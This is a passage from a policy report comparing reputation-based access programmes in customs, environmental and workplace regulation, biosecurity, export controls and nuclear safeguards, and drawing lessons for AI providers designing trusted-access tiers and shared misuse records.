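| Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT), run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | Documents describing the company's security, and a check of its customs history | Lower risk scores for cargo and access to faster lanes | Reviews of security practices and a daily search of seizure records |

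### Graduated driver licensing

In North Carolina's graduated licensing scheme, a teenager needs six months without a conviction for a moving traffic offence before she can drive unsupervised. She needs another six before the state lifts its limits on night driving and passengers. The scheme combines a clean-record rule with restrictions that apply to every beginner.

Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) reviewed 34 studies of such schemes for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of health research. In a scheme's first year, crashes per head among 16-year-olds fell by between 8% and 27%, with a median of 15.5%. The median fall in crashes that caused injuries was 21%.

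Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) compared fatal crashes across American states from 1986 to 2007 to see what happened as teenagers under graduated licensing got older. Strong schemes, which limited both night driving and passengers, were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but 12% more among 18-year-olds. Nationally, they estimated 1,348 fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds since 1996 and 1,086 more among 18-year-olds, which would cancel about four-fifths of the gain. One possible reason is that most states exempt people who apply at 18, so a teenager can skip the stages by waiting and then start driving with no experience.

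A better estimate comes from 2015, when Masten and other researchers pooled the American studies for the federal road safety agency. They found that crashes fell by 16% at age 16 and 11% at 17, with little or no change at 18 and 19.

These studies compare whole schemes, so they can't isolate the effect of the clean-record rule. Pinar Karaca-Mandic and Greg Ridgeway came closer in 2010 by separating how much teenagers drove from how well they drove. They found that crashes fell because teenagers drove less, especially at night, and that their driving was no better after they had been through the scheme.

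For an AI provider, this is good evidence for limiting what newcomers can do, but weak evidence for using a clean record to decide when the limits end. Young drivers also crash mostly because they are inexperienced, which practice can fix, but practice doesn't make someone safer if they plan misuse and are willing to wait. If the rise at 18 is real, it suggests that routes that bypass the early stages are risky. Anthropic has such a route, since a testing firm can apply for Red Team Access without having used Defense Access.

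### Performance Track

The EPA launched Performance Track, which it called its flagship voluntary programme, in 2000. The agency reasoned that factories with good records needed less oversight, so inspectors could spend their time on riskier sites. In *Performance Track's Postmortem*, Coglianese and Nash (2014) studied which factories joined and what the agency knew about them.

The programme was fairly easy to join. The EPA accepted 783 of 1,044 applications (75%) and did not visit any site before admitting it. Over the programme's life it made about 250 visits, covering less than a third of members. In 2003 it visited 24 sites and found that 15 had substandard environmental management systems, although all had passed the paper review. The EPA then required an independent assessment of each applicant's system, and such problems became less common.

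The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007) compared a random sample of programme members with their industry averages. Twenty-two of the 35 members with usable compliance records did better than average, and 22 of the 27 that reported toxic releases released less than average. The EPA took this as confirmation that members led their peers.

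Coglianese and Nash object that a site can be better than average without being a top performer. A few heavy polluters can also raise an industry's average so far that most of its factories fall below it, so a random group of non-members might have looked good too. Thirteen of the 35 members had more compliance problems than their industry's average, a poor result for a group the EPA had singled out for lighter inspection.

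The records of the whole membership showed similar problems. About 25% of members had received a notice of violation in the previous five years, and 8% had paid penalties, though some of these cases may date from before they joined. One member had faced seven formal enforcement actions in five years but had no current violation classed as significant.

By August 2006 the EPA had not asked any Performance Track member to leave because of compliance violations. By January 2007 it had asked 45 to leave, 20 for not sending in reports and 25 for inadequate management systems. Unlike violators in Harrington's scheme, who move to a strictly inspected group, Performance Track members could keep their lighter inspections after inspectors caught them breaking the rules, so they had less reason to comply.

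Members also chose their own improvement goals. Only two of 30 sampled members met all of theirs within three years. The EPA replied that these were "stretch goals" and that members had met over half of the individual commitments. It had told members it would not remove them for missing a goal, which encouraged ambition but made the goals useless for deciding who should stay. Removing members for missing goals would have given them good reason to choose easy ones.

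Coglianese and Nash matched five members with five similar sites that had never applied, and also analysed a survey of 3,947 facilities. Members stood out most clearly for their sociability. They cared more about government recognition and reached out more to officials and community groups, but they stood out less clearly on environmental performance. An AI programme that gives credit for conference talks and public partnerships could easily select for sociability too.

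The reward was too small to change much. In 2004 the EPA estimated that lighter regulation would save each member about $1,350 a year. At the monthly discount factor of 0.98 used for the penetration tester, losing those savings permanently would be equivalent to a factory losing about $5,500 today. Members that had been penalised had paid an average of about $150,000 each, so ordinary enforcement gave them a much stronger reason to comply. Public recognition also had some value, and in a 2006 survey members ranked regulatory benefits last of twelve reasons for joining.

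Even the promised relief from inspections varied by state, because state agencies do much of the inspecting. By September 2006 only fifteen states had agreed to give members low priority for inspection, some with conditions. The EPA judged states partly on how many inspections they carried out, so a state that inspected members less often risked a worse evaluation.

Environmental groups, members of Congress and journalists increasingly questioned whether members deserved their status, and some EPA staff thought the programme took resources from regulation. In December 2008 a newspaper quoted Lisa Jackson, who would soon head the EPA, calling it a "window-dressing" programme. She ended it the next spring, and all 547 remaining members lost their privileges at once, including those with spotless records, much as foreign users of Anthropic's models did in 2026.

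In The Regulatory Review's *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?* (2014), Coglianese and Nash conclude that Performance Track "never achieved any demonstrable success". This judgement about the evidence leaves open whether some members improved because of the programme. The EPA collected performance data only from applicants, so it could not compare their progress with that of non-applicants.

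### Voluntary Protection Programs

The EPA modelled Performance Track on OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which still had about 2,300 member sites in 2013. OSHA does review each workplace in person before admitting it, which should make selection more reliable, but it turns few applicants away. Coglianese and Nash report approval rates of 83% to 99% in the four regions that kept good records. Weak candidates may not bother to apply, or the review may be lenient.

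The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised OSHA's oversight of members in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). Workers had died at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008. GAO found nothing in the programme's files on those sites to show that staff had reconsidered the sites' membership or done anything else in response.

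Dangerous work can kill people even at a well-run site, but some of these sites had violations related to the deaths, and one had seven serious violations. OSHA's inspectors had recorded those violations, and some sites that no longer met the programme's standard still kept their status.

An AI company could make the same mistake if one team investigated abuse and another managed its trusted tiers. A simple safeguard would be to suspend promotion automatically when the abuse team opens a serious case, and to resume it only after the tier team records a decision.

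GAO also found that 12% of the sites had at least one three-year injury or illness rate above their industry's average. In 2011, journalists at the Center for Public Integrity put the figure at about 13% and counted 80 deaths at member sites since 2000. These figures cannot show whether members are safer overall than similar workplaces, because they don't include deaths at those workplaces. Most members had below-average injury rates, but OSHA had required that for admission.

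OSHA paid the polling company Gallup to estimate how far the programme reduced injuries. GAO judged the study "not reliable or valid", so the effect remains unknown. After GAO's report, OSHA's acting head instructed regional offices to tighten their policies, procedures and oversight (Barab, 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*).

### The customs partnership

C-TPAT began in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. According to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026), it has almost 11,000 members, including importers, airlines, trucking companies and customs brokers. Members accounted for over half of US imports by value in 2023.

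The programme has three tiers. A company is "certified" when CBP accepts its application, "validated" when specialists have confirmed that it meets the minimum security standards, and "exceeding" if it does more than those standards require. CBP's software gives every arriving shipment a risk score, which may be lower for companies in higher tiers. A lower score generally makes an examination less likely.

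The weak point is the first tier, where companies can receive benefits before anyone has confirmed that their security matches what they reported. GAO's *Cargo Security* criticised this in 2005. CBP answered that it already checked applicants' customs violations and consulted intelligence before granting benefits. But a smuggler who has never been caught would pass both checks. GAO also found that the later validation was too weak to verify that members' security measures matched their descriptions. Twenty years later, certified companies are still conditionally entitled to benefits on entry.

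It is hard to establish whether members' cargo actually got fewer examinations. CBP had compiled examination rates for members and non-members since 2012, but GAO found in 2017 that the data had too many problems to support a comparison. In 2026 GAO reported that CBP had since addressed its 2017 recommendations, but it gave no new comparison. A company deciding whether to invest in better security therefore could not verify the main reward.

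From fiscal year 2020 to 2024, members were involved in about 2,200 of roughly 215,000 smuggling and other security incidents, or 1%. But 81% of all incidents involved express parcel carriers, which are not on GAO's list of eligible businesses. If few of the members' incidents involved express parcels, members were involved in about 5% of the rest. The 2,200 also exclude incidents that members or CBP's field offices reported, because headquarters logged only those its own staff had spotted.

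CBP's guidance requires staff to analyse every incident that involves a member. They completed 35 of these analyses in five years, covering less than 2% of the incidents. Officials told GAO that the guidance was outdated and that they decided case by case. CBP's records show that it suspended or removed 166 of the 480 members involved in incidents, but GAO found duplicates and gaps in those records.

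In September 2021 officers seized prescription medicine in one airline's cargo, but programme staff decided not to analyse the incident and did not record why. The airline was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023. CBP reinstated it in April 2024, and it was involved in another 76 incidents by the end of September, including one on the day it was reinstated. GAO found no sign that CBP took further action that year.

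The 76 incidents may overstate how far the airline's security had slipped. Around 2024 CBP started recording small trademark violations and chemicals used to make fentanyl, and incidents involving members rose fourfold in a year. An airline also carries huge numbers of packages that other people packed. Air and sea carriers make up less than 1% of members but were involved in most of the logged incidents, probably because they handle so much cargo. CBP would need to know the airline's incidents per shipment, under one consistent definition, to judge it fairly. An AI provider that raised its filters' sensitivity would have the same trouble comparing a user's flags from before and after the change.

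CBP had not estimated how much staff time incidents would take, partly because officials did not expect members to be involved in any. A provider that assumes its top tier is safe could understaff its investigations in the same way.

### Why members' better results prove little

In the three American programmes, companies chose whether to apply. Those that already behaved well had more to gain from public recognition and less to fear from the entry check, so they were more likely to join. This selection bias can make members look better than other companies even if joining changes nothing.

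Suppose 300 of an industry's 1,000 factories are careful and 700 are ordinary. Each year, 2% of the careful factories and 10% of the ordinary ones break the rules. A voluntary programme attracts 60% of the careful factories and 10% of the ordinary ones, but does not change how any of them behave.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Careful factories | 180 | 120 |
| Ordinary factories | 70 | 630 |
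| Share that break the rules each year | 4.2% | 8.7% |
| Share caught if inspectors catch every violation | 4.2% | 8.7% |
| Share caught if inspectors catch only half of members' violations | 2.1% | 8.7% |

Members break the rules half as often as non-members, so the agency could announce a success. The last row adds a second distortion, caused by the reward itself. Inspectors visit members less often and so catch fewer of their violations, which makes members appear four times as law-abiding as non-members. An AI provider that monitored trusted users less would also record fewer of their violations.

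Lighter control can also attract riskier applicants. A smuggler gains more from lighter inspection than an honest importer does, so he has a stronger reason to join C-TPAT if he thinks he can pass the entry check. A trusted AI tier that relaxes safeguards is attractive to misusers for the same reason. A provider therefore can't assume that volunteers are safer than other users. Whether they are may depend on how hard the entry check is to fool.

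Comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones removes part of the bias, because both groups wanted to join. Coglianese and Nash report such a comparison for the EPA's Performance Track. In two of three statistical models, accepted sites released about three million pounds less toxic material on average than rejected ones. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the releases were weighted by the risk they posed. The data mostly covered years before the sites joined, so even the first result reflects how well the EPA chose sites rather than an effect of the programme.

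In *Evaluating the Social Effects of Environmental Leadership Programs*, Borck, Coglianese and Nash argue that evaluators have to rule out other explanations for members' results before crediting the programme. Graduated driver licensing is easier to evaluate because states impose it on nearly all young beginners and adopted it at different times. Researchers can compare teenagers in states that had the scheme with those in states that did not yet have it, though they still have to allow for teenagers who wait until 18 to get a licence.

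An AI provider could test the effect of a reputation tier by offering it to some groups of customers a year before others. If users who could earn promotion broke fewer rules than similar users who could not, the prospect of promotion would be the likely reason. To measure the effect of promotion itself, the provider could immediately promote a random half of the users who had met the standard and promote the rest six months later. In both tests, the provider would need to monitor every group equally closely.

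Trials comparing two groups of users would work for common violations such as account sharing. If 2% of users broke a rule each year, a provider would need about 2,300 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1%. For a serious attack that one user in 10,000 commits each year, detecting a fall by half would take about 470,000 users in each group, probably far more than any trusted tier will have.

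## Vetting and licensing in biology, exports and nuclear material

Governments have long controlled who may hold dangerous germs, advanced chipmaking equipment and nuclear material, all of which have legitimate uses. They base these decisions mainly on identity, security, criminal history and foreign policy. A holder with a bad record can lose access in any of these fields, but a good record brings extra privileges only in a few cases, all in exports and nuclear trade.

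### Registration for dangerous germs

In the United States, a laboratory needs a registration to hold anthrax, Ebola virus, ricin or any of several dozen other pathogens and toxins. Its application lists the agents it wants, the work it plans, the rooms it will use and everyone who will have access. Inspectors then visit, and the laboratory gets its certificate once it meets every requirement. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025), which runs the system, reports that at the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had approval to work with the agents.

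Each of those people has to pass an electronic records check by the FBI, which is valid for three years. The programme granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Seven of those refused were in the country unlawfully, six had a serious criminal conviction, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a formal ruling of mental incapacity. Four of the 18 appealed, and all four lost.

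The check therefore covers only certain kinds of past conduct. An old fraud conviction can bar a scientist, but years of careless work with samples would not show up. Good conduct also brings no advantage, since a researcher with twenty clean years faces the same check as a newcomer.

Conduct in the laboratory matters more for organisations. The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024, nearly one for each registered organisation. An organisation with serious problems normally has 30 days to fix them. It can instead volunteer for a corrective action plan, with technical help and close monitoring from the programme. Such a plan resembles the strict group in Harrington's scheme, except that an organisation can stay on it for years. One plan that began in 2020 was still running in 2024.

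The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations that year, and it takes the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most organisations follow the rules. Because it inspects so often, that claim is much better supported than the EPA's praise for Performance Track's members was, though a reluctance to punish would produce the same figures.

Some controls apply regardless of the holder's record. A laboratory needs approval for each transfer of an agent, and for experiments such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug if that could make the disease harder to control. In 2024 the programme approved 231 transfers and both of the restricted experiments that laboratories proposed. An AI provider could similarly ask even its most trusted users to get approval for a few especially dangerous tasks.

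Laboratories reported no thefts in 2024. By the rule of three, as many as one approved person in about 3,000 could still be stealing something each year, or three people across the programme. This estimate assumes that laboratories would notice a theft, but a thief could take a sample of bacteria too small to show in the inventory and grow more from it. Inventories can also show losses that did not happen, since eight of the nine losses reported that year turned out to be record-keeping problems.

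### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory in Maryland, acted alone. He had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than twenty years. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so the case never went to trial.

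Investigators traced the spores to a flask that Ivins had created and kept, then ruled out everyone else with access to it. Just before both mailings, he had worked alone late at night in the laboratory that held the flask, and he could not explain why. The department also cites his habit of posting packages from distant towns under false names, and suggests he feared the Army would end his vaccine programme, which revived after the attacks.

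Independent reviewers questioned the genetic evidence. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the spores in the letters and the flask shared genetic features consistent with the FBI's account, but that investigators had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising separately. The head of the review panel told the Associated Press (2011) that the evidence was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated". GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) reports that the FBI had no comprehensive framework for validating the genetic tests and that one contractor skipped a key step.

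None of these reviewers judged whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI replied in PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* that it had never relied on the science alone. But the genetic link to the flask narrowed the list of suspects, so any weakness in that link weakens the argument that nobody else could have carried out the attacks.

If the department is right, Ivins's long career with anthrax gave no useful warning, because his motive developed late, when his life's work seemed about to fail. He need not have planned the attack for years. A record built before such pressure begins is weak evidence of how someone will behave under it. An AI provider would face the same problem with a penetration tester whose firm was suddenly close to bankruptcy.

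A federal judge later ordered a panel of experts to study the case. The panel concluded that Ivins's decades of mental illness should have kept him from working with dangerous pathogens, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. CBS News reports that he had named his former psychiatrist on disclosure forms, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her notes. He kept his laboratory access until November 2007, according to a news report carried by Rutgers NJMS, a medical school in New Jersey.

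The panel had the benefit of hindsight. Many scientists have had a serious mental illness, and very few of them have attacked anyone. If a tenth of today's 8,902 approved people had such a history, a rule against it would exclude about 890 in the hope of stopping one attacker, and would give the others a strong reason to avoid treatment. Current rules are narrower. Institutions that hold the most dangerous agents, a little over half of those registered, must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. Colleagues and supervisors can notice a change in someone's behaviour, but an AI provider reading a customer's prompts probably could not.

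The investigation also harmed Steven Hatfill, whom the department later cleared. He had worked at the same laboratory and became publicly known as a person of interest in 2002. He had had access to the same strain of anthrax, knew how an attack by post might work and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic used against the disease. But the prescriptions were also consistent with treatment for an infection he had at the time, and he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. Investigators looked into 1,040 people in all, more than 400 of them in depth. If everyone investigated had received a lasting mark, nearly all of those marked would have been innocent.

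### Customer checks by DNA companies

Laboratories can also order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. Someone could use this service to build a dangerous virus without getting a sample of it. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes how leading companies formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed to check the sequence and the customer, keep records, and report worrying orders to the authorities.

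The US government turned similar practices into a funding condition in 2024. According to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a post on an online forum, DNA companies have to attest that they screen customers and sequences, report suspicious orders to the FBI and keep records of orders. Scientists with federal research money may buy only from companies that comply, but privately funded buyers can buy from other companies.

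Even this rule is now uncertain. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, but as of September 2026 the US health department's web page on it, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, still listed no new version. Under the 2024 framework, the definition of a dangerous sequence could widen from 13 October 2026, after a review by several agencies, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *FAQs*. In ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group asks Congress to support screening for buyers without federal funds. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials similarly called for mandatory screening in June.

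Consortium members check the sequence in every order, whoever places it. A regular customer probably gets through the identity check faster, but years of harmless orders don't entitle that customer to a dangerous sequence. A member can also hold an order while it asks what the DNA is for. AI models answer within seconds, but a provider could likewise hold a few of the most sensitive requests until a person had reviewed them.

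Laboratories can avoid the companies by buying a benchtop machine that makes DNA. The Johns Hopkins centre says manufacturers should build sequence screening into these machines. Open-weight AI models pose the same problem, since their safeguards have to work on equipment the user controls.

### Trusted factories in China

The Validated End-User programme has come closer to rewarding a good track record. The US Commerce Department set it up in 2007 to let approved foreign sites receive controlled American goods without a separate licence for each shipment. A committee from several departments considers whether the applicant has done only civilian work, has complied with US export controls, can follow the programme's rules and will accept visits by American officials. It also looks at the applicant's business relationships and at how well the host country controls exports. The committee must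 approve a site unanimously but can remove one by majority vote.

Two of those criteria concern past conduct, but Samsung and SK hynix, two South Korean makers of memory chips, received much broader privileges for their factories in China mainly for diplomatic and economic reasons. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China but gave both companies a temporary waiver. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole* (2025), the department extended their permission a year later through the Validated End-User list, after working with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies. The main exception was equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits, according to *Export Authorizations Expanded for Chinese Facilities of Korean Companies*, an article by the trade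 law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

In August 2025 the department announced that it would remove both companies' sites. The formal notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), does not accuse any of them of a violation. The programme existed to allow exports without a specific licence, but the bureau called it a "loophole" because it let foreign firms send chipmaking equipment to China that way, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Revoke VEU Status for China Facilities* (2025) reports.

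The third site on the removal list was Intel's former factory in Dalian. SK hynix had finished buying the factory earlier that year, but the entry was still in Intel's name. Even a short government list can be out of date about who owns a site, which matters if a buyer can take over the previous owner's trusted status.

After 31 December 2025 the factories needed licences again. The department said it would approve licences to keep existing factories running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. Reuters reported at the end of December that Washington had given Samsung and SK hynix annual approvals for 2026. The bureau had expected the removals to produce 1,000 extra licence applications a year, at about half an hour of paperwork each. Companies of this size would lose far more money from a long wait for a machine part, or from having to seek permission each year to keep operating,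 than from those 500 hours of paperwork.

The companies had held their broader privileges for about 26 months and, as with the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, lost them for policy reasons. If users of a trusted AI tier expected to lose access in a similar way after 26 months on average, the threat of exclusion would, with the penetration tester's numbers, deter misuse worth up to about $9,800, a third of the original $29,400.

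### The country tiers for AI chips

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration extended this kind of sorting to whole countries with its AI diffusion rule, which put them in three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. The United States and 18 allies faced few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were almost entirely excluded. Every other country, including Switzerland, Poland and India, was limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips over three years.

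A middle-tier country could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. Companies could also apply for Validated End-User status, which let them buy much more if they met security requirements. These routes gave governments and companies some reason to improve their controls. But initial access depended only on location, so a careful Swiss data centre began with less than a careless one in an allied country.

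The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of it was due to apply. The Commerce Department objected that the rule burdened companies and damaged relations with the dozens of countries it had put in a second tier. Because the tiers never took full effect, nobody can tell whether countries would have tightened their controls to get more chips. The episode suggests that tiers based on nationality offend governments in a way that a decision about one company may not.

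### Fewer inspections for states with a clean record

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under a standard agreement, a state declares its material and inspectors verify the declaration. If they find nothing missing, the agency can conclude that the *declared* material remained in peaceful use, but it has only limited ways to look for secret activities.

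A state can also accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and short-notice access to more places. The agency combines what they find with satellite images, trade data and other evidence. If it finds no sign that the state has diverted or hidden material, it draws its "broader conclusion" that *all* the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It can then make fewer routine inspections. For spent reactor fuel, for example, it can aim to detect a diversion within a year instead of three months.

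More than 70 states have this status, and the agency reconsiders it every year. A state accepts closer scrutiny before it gets fewer inspections, whereas the customs partnership does the reverse. The agency's order is worth copying, and an AI provider could do so by offering faster promotion to testers who let it contact their clients.

One objection is that the agency can report only that it found no sign of hidden material. Before 1991, for example, Iraq had a clean record at its declared sites while it ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The Additional Protocol, largely a response to that failure, makes hiding material harder but not impossible. Russia and some other states have also complained that inspections tailored to each state leave the agency too much discretion. A uniform rule would be easier to defend as fair but also easier for a cheating state to plan around.

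South Korea is an example of recovery. In 2004, soon after its protocol took effect, it disclosed that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium, both in small quantities, in undeclared experiments. The agency investigated, found no sign that the work had continued, and reached the broader conclusion four years later. South Korea would have had more reason to stay silent if it had expected permanent disgrace. A provider that wants organisations to report their own incidents should likewise give them a way to recover.

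### The exception for India

In September 2008, a good record helped India get access to nuclear trade that had been closed to it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 45 countries that coordinate their nuclear exports, normally required buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to put all their nuclear facilities under inspection, which India refused to do. India had also never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested weapons in 1974 and 1998. The group made an exception and let its members sell India fuel and reactors for civilian use.

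The Bush administration, which led the campaign for the waiver, pointed to India's record of not passing nuclear technology to other countries. Pakistan's A. Q. Khan network, by contrast, had sold equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. India also promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to inspectors, continue its voluntary halt to testing and keep strict export controls. The United States had other motives, including closer relations with India as China grew stronger.

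Opponents gave more weight to India's conduct as a customer than to its conduct as an exporter, which supporters emphasized. India had made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and suppliers had formed the group because of that test. In the terms of an access scheme, India had misused a lower tier and was now asking for a higher one. Its conduct as a customer seems more relevant to whether it would misuse new supplies, though inspectors would now watch the imported material, and 34 years had passed since the test.

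The waiver also affected the incentives of states that had joined the treaty. They had given up nuclear weapons partly in return for civilian trade, and India now got much of that trade while keeping its weapons. Imported fuel could also free India's own scarce uranium for military use, even if India kept every promise about the imports. An AI provider could face the same problem if a user did her permitted work with a trusted model and used the time she saved to do something harmful with an open one.

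Austria, Ireland and New Zealand wanted trade to end automatically if India tested again, but the group settled for a commitment to consult. India had already gone ten years without a test before the waiver, so its restraint since then is weak evidence that the waiver changed its behaviour.

### How AI access differs

India is the only case here in which a good record helped the holder gain access to something more dangerous. The IAEA's broader conclusion and Validated End-User status reward good conduct with fewer checks on things the holder could already get. In biology, a laboratory that has worked safely with a mild pathogen still has to apply separately to work with Ebola. A reputation tier that moved AI users up from explanations of software flaws to working attack code would therefore have little precedent in these fields.

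| Item | Physical control | Number of users | Legal penalties | Ease of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Locked laboratories and inventories, but a trace can multiply | 8,902 people in 230 organisations | Prison for unapproved possession | The laboratory must destroy its stock or transfer it |
| Synthetic DNA | The company controls it until it ships | Many laboratories and companies | Mainly the loss of federal research funds | The company can refuse the next order |
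| Chipmaking equipment | Large machines at known sites | A short list of approved sites | Prison and heavy fines | New deliveries stop, but installed machines stay |
| Nuclear material | Inspectors measure it, seal it and film it | Over 70 states with the broader conclusion | Sanctions against the state | Supplies stop, but reactors stay |
| AI model run by its provider | The provider keeps the model and the user keeps the output | Potentially thousands of organisations and many more individuals | Mostly contract terms, plus ordinary criminal law | Immediate for the model, impossible for past output |

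An AI provider can monitor use much more closely than a regulator of pathogens can, because it can log every request as it happens, while inspectors visit a pathogen laboratory about once a year. But the logs don't show what the user does with the model's answer. Attack code is also easier to copy than any bacterium, and an inventory check would not reveal that a user had taken it.

The number of users makes close inspection much harder. If a provider had 10,000 approved organisations and inspected them as often as the pathogen programme inspects its own, it would need about 8,500 visits a year. The pathogen programme refused 18 people in 2024, few enough for officials to consider each one carefully. Anthropic bans millions of accounts a year, so it has to rely on automated judgements for most of them. It could still have staff carefully review members of a top tier if that tier had only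 a few hundred.

Legal penalties provide much of the deterrence in the older regimes. Someone legally barred from holding select agents can be imprisoned for up to ten years just for having them, and a wilful breach of US export controls can bring up to twenty. Prosecutors can bring either charge before any attack takes place. Someone who lies to get into a trusted AI tier, however, mainly breaches a contract, unless the lie amounts to fraud or they use the model to commit a crime. AI tiers therefore have to rely more on the threat of losing access. Governments could change this by making it an offence to obtain restricted access by deception, at least for the most dangerous models.

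AI access is also the easiest to withdraw. A provider can cut off a user within seconds, so it can promote her on weaker evidence than a government would want before shipping her a pathogen. But a provider or a government can also remove users who have done nothing wrong, without warning. Samsung and SK hynix, by contrast, had four months to prepare. A provider could suspend access immediately when it suspects misuse, but give similar notice, where the law allows, when it changes its policy.

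## Keeping a record that several providers can use

In the earlier example, the threat of exclusion could deter $29,400 of misuse, but only about $2,220 if the user could move to a competitor after four months. If providers shared their records, the amount would return to $29,400.

Sharing records would also increase the harm from a mistake. If a competitor accepts her after four months, a wrongful exclusion costs her about $7,400. With a 10% chance of a false flag on the hospital job, she expects to lose $740, which is less than the $1,000 fee, so she takes the job. If every provider excludes her, she expects to lose $9,800 and declines. Providers that shared records would have to cut the chance of a false flag to about 1% for her to accept.

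Anthropic currently treats a customer's Claude and Claude Console accounts as separate organisations, and approval for one does not carry over to the other, even though the same company runs both.

### A bureau on the model of credit reporting

A central bureau could work like this:

1. Providers verify each user's identity and report confirmed violations to the bureau, along with how much relevant work the user did without one.
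2. The bureau matches reports about the same person or firm and combines them in one file.
3. When the user applies for a trusted tier, the provider requests the file.
4. The provider makes its own decision and tells the user if the file counted against her.
5. The user can read the file and dispute anything in it.

Credit bureaus have kept shared records of people's debts for decades and still make many mistakes. For a 2012 report to Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people check their credit reports from the three national bureaus with expert help. About 26% found at least one potentially important error, and 21% got a bureau to change a report after disputing it. The correction changed the credit scores of 13% and moved about 5% into a better risk category, in which lenders would probably charge them less.

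The study missed errors that nobody noticed, and some of the deleted entries may have been correct ones that a lender didn't bother to defend. Still, if an AI bureau made the kind of error that slightly raises a borrower's interest rate, a researcher could lose her main working tool.

Mistaken identity would be a particular problem. Suppose the bureau lists 100,000 banned people and compares them with a million applicants. That makes 100 billion comparisons, so a matching system that was wrong once in 100 million comparisons would confuse 1,000 innocent applicants with someone on the list. People whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet would be especially likely to be misidentified.

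US law normally gives a credit bureau 30 days to investigate a dispute and requires it to correct or delete whatever it can't verify. In practice, bureaus pass most disputes to the lender that supplied the entry. A lender can check whether a payment arrived. But an AI provider that rechecks its own flag may just repeat its first guess about what the user intended, so somebody else would need to read the conversation.

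Cifas runs a shared fraud database for British banks and other companies. It is a closer precedent than a credit bureau because it records accusations of wrongdoing, as an AI bureau would. Members may file a case only if the evidence is strong enough to take to the police, and an entry normally lasts six years. An AI bureau could adopt the same standard, which would keep automated flags out of the shared file.

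Providers would also need a reason to contribute to the bureau, since each would prefer to read its competitors' reports without writing any. British credit bureaus follow a rule of reciprocity, so a lender that shares only its default data can't see other kinds of data from other lenders. A similar rule would encourage AI providers to report good conduct as well as bad.

Finally, the file would be dangerous. Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks, even when only one provider does it. In 2017 hackers stole data on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. A stolen AI conduct file might reveal which scientists work on which pathogens, so the bureau should store each finding and its date but never the conversation behind it.

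### Warnings between companies

Providers can share only warnings about serious misuse instead of full user files. When a company confirms a case, it sends the others information that might help them find the same person, such as email addresses, payment details and techniques. Each recipient then searches its own logs and decides for itself what to do.

AI companies already do some of this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that by April 2026 the three companies were also using the Forum to detect forbidden distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while the other two companies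 and the Forum declined to comment. Anthropic says in its September threat report that it shared intelligence from its cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

None of these accounts describes a shared list of banned customers, or a way for an honest customer to take a good record from one company to another. Distillation is also unusual misuse because it directly costs the companies money. Their willingness to cooperate against it is weak evidence that they would try as hard to warn one another about a dishonest penetration tester.

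Social media companies have gone further through a programme called Lantern, which started in 2023. They use it to exchange signals about accounts that break their rules against child sexual exploitation. A signal is a clue rather than proof, and each company has to investigate before it acts. During the pilot, the file-sharing service Mega shared web addresses that led Meta to remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages. The removals show how much one company's information can help another, but not how many innocent accounts the signals affected.

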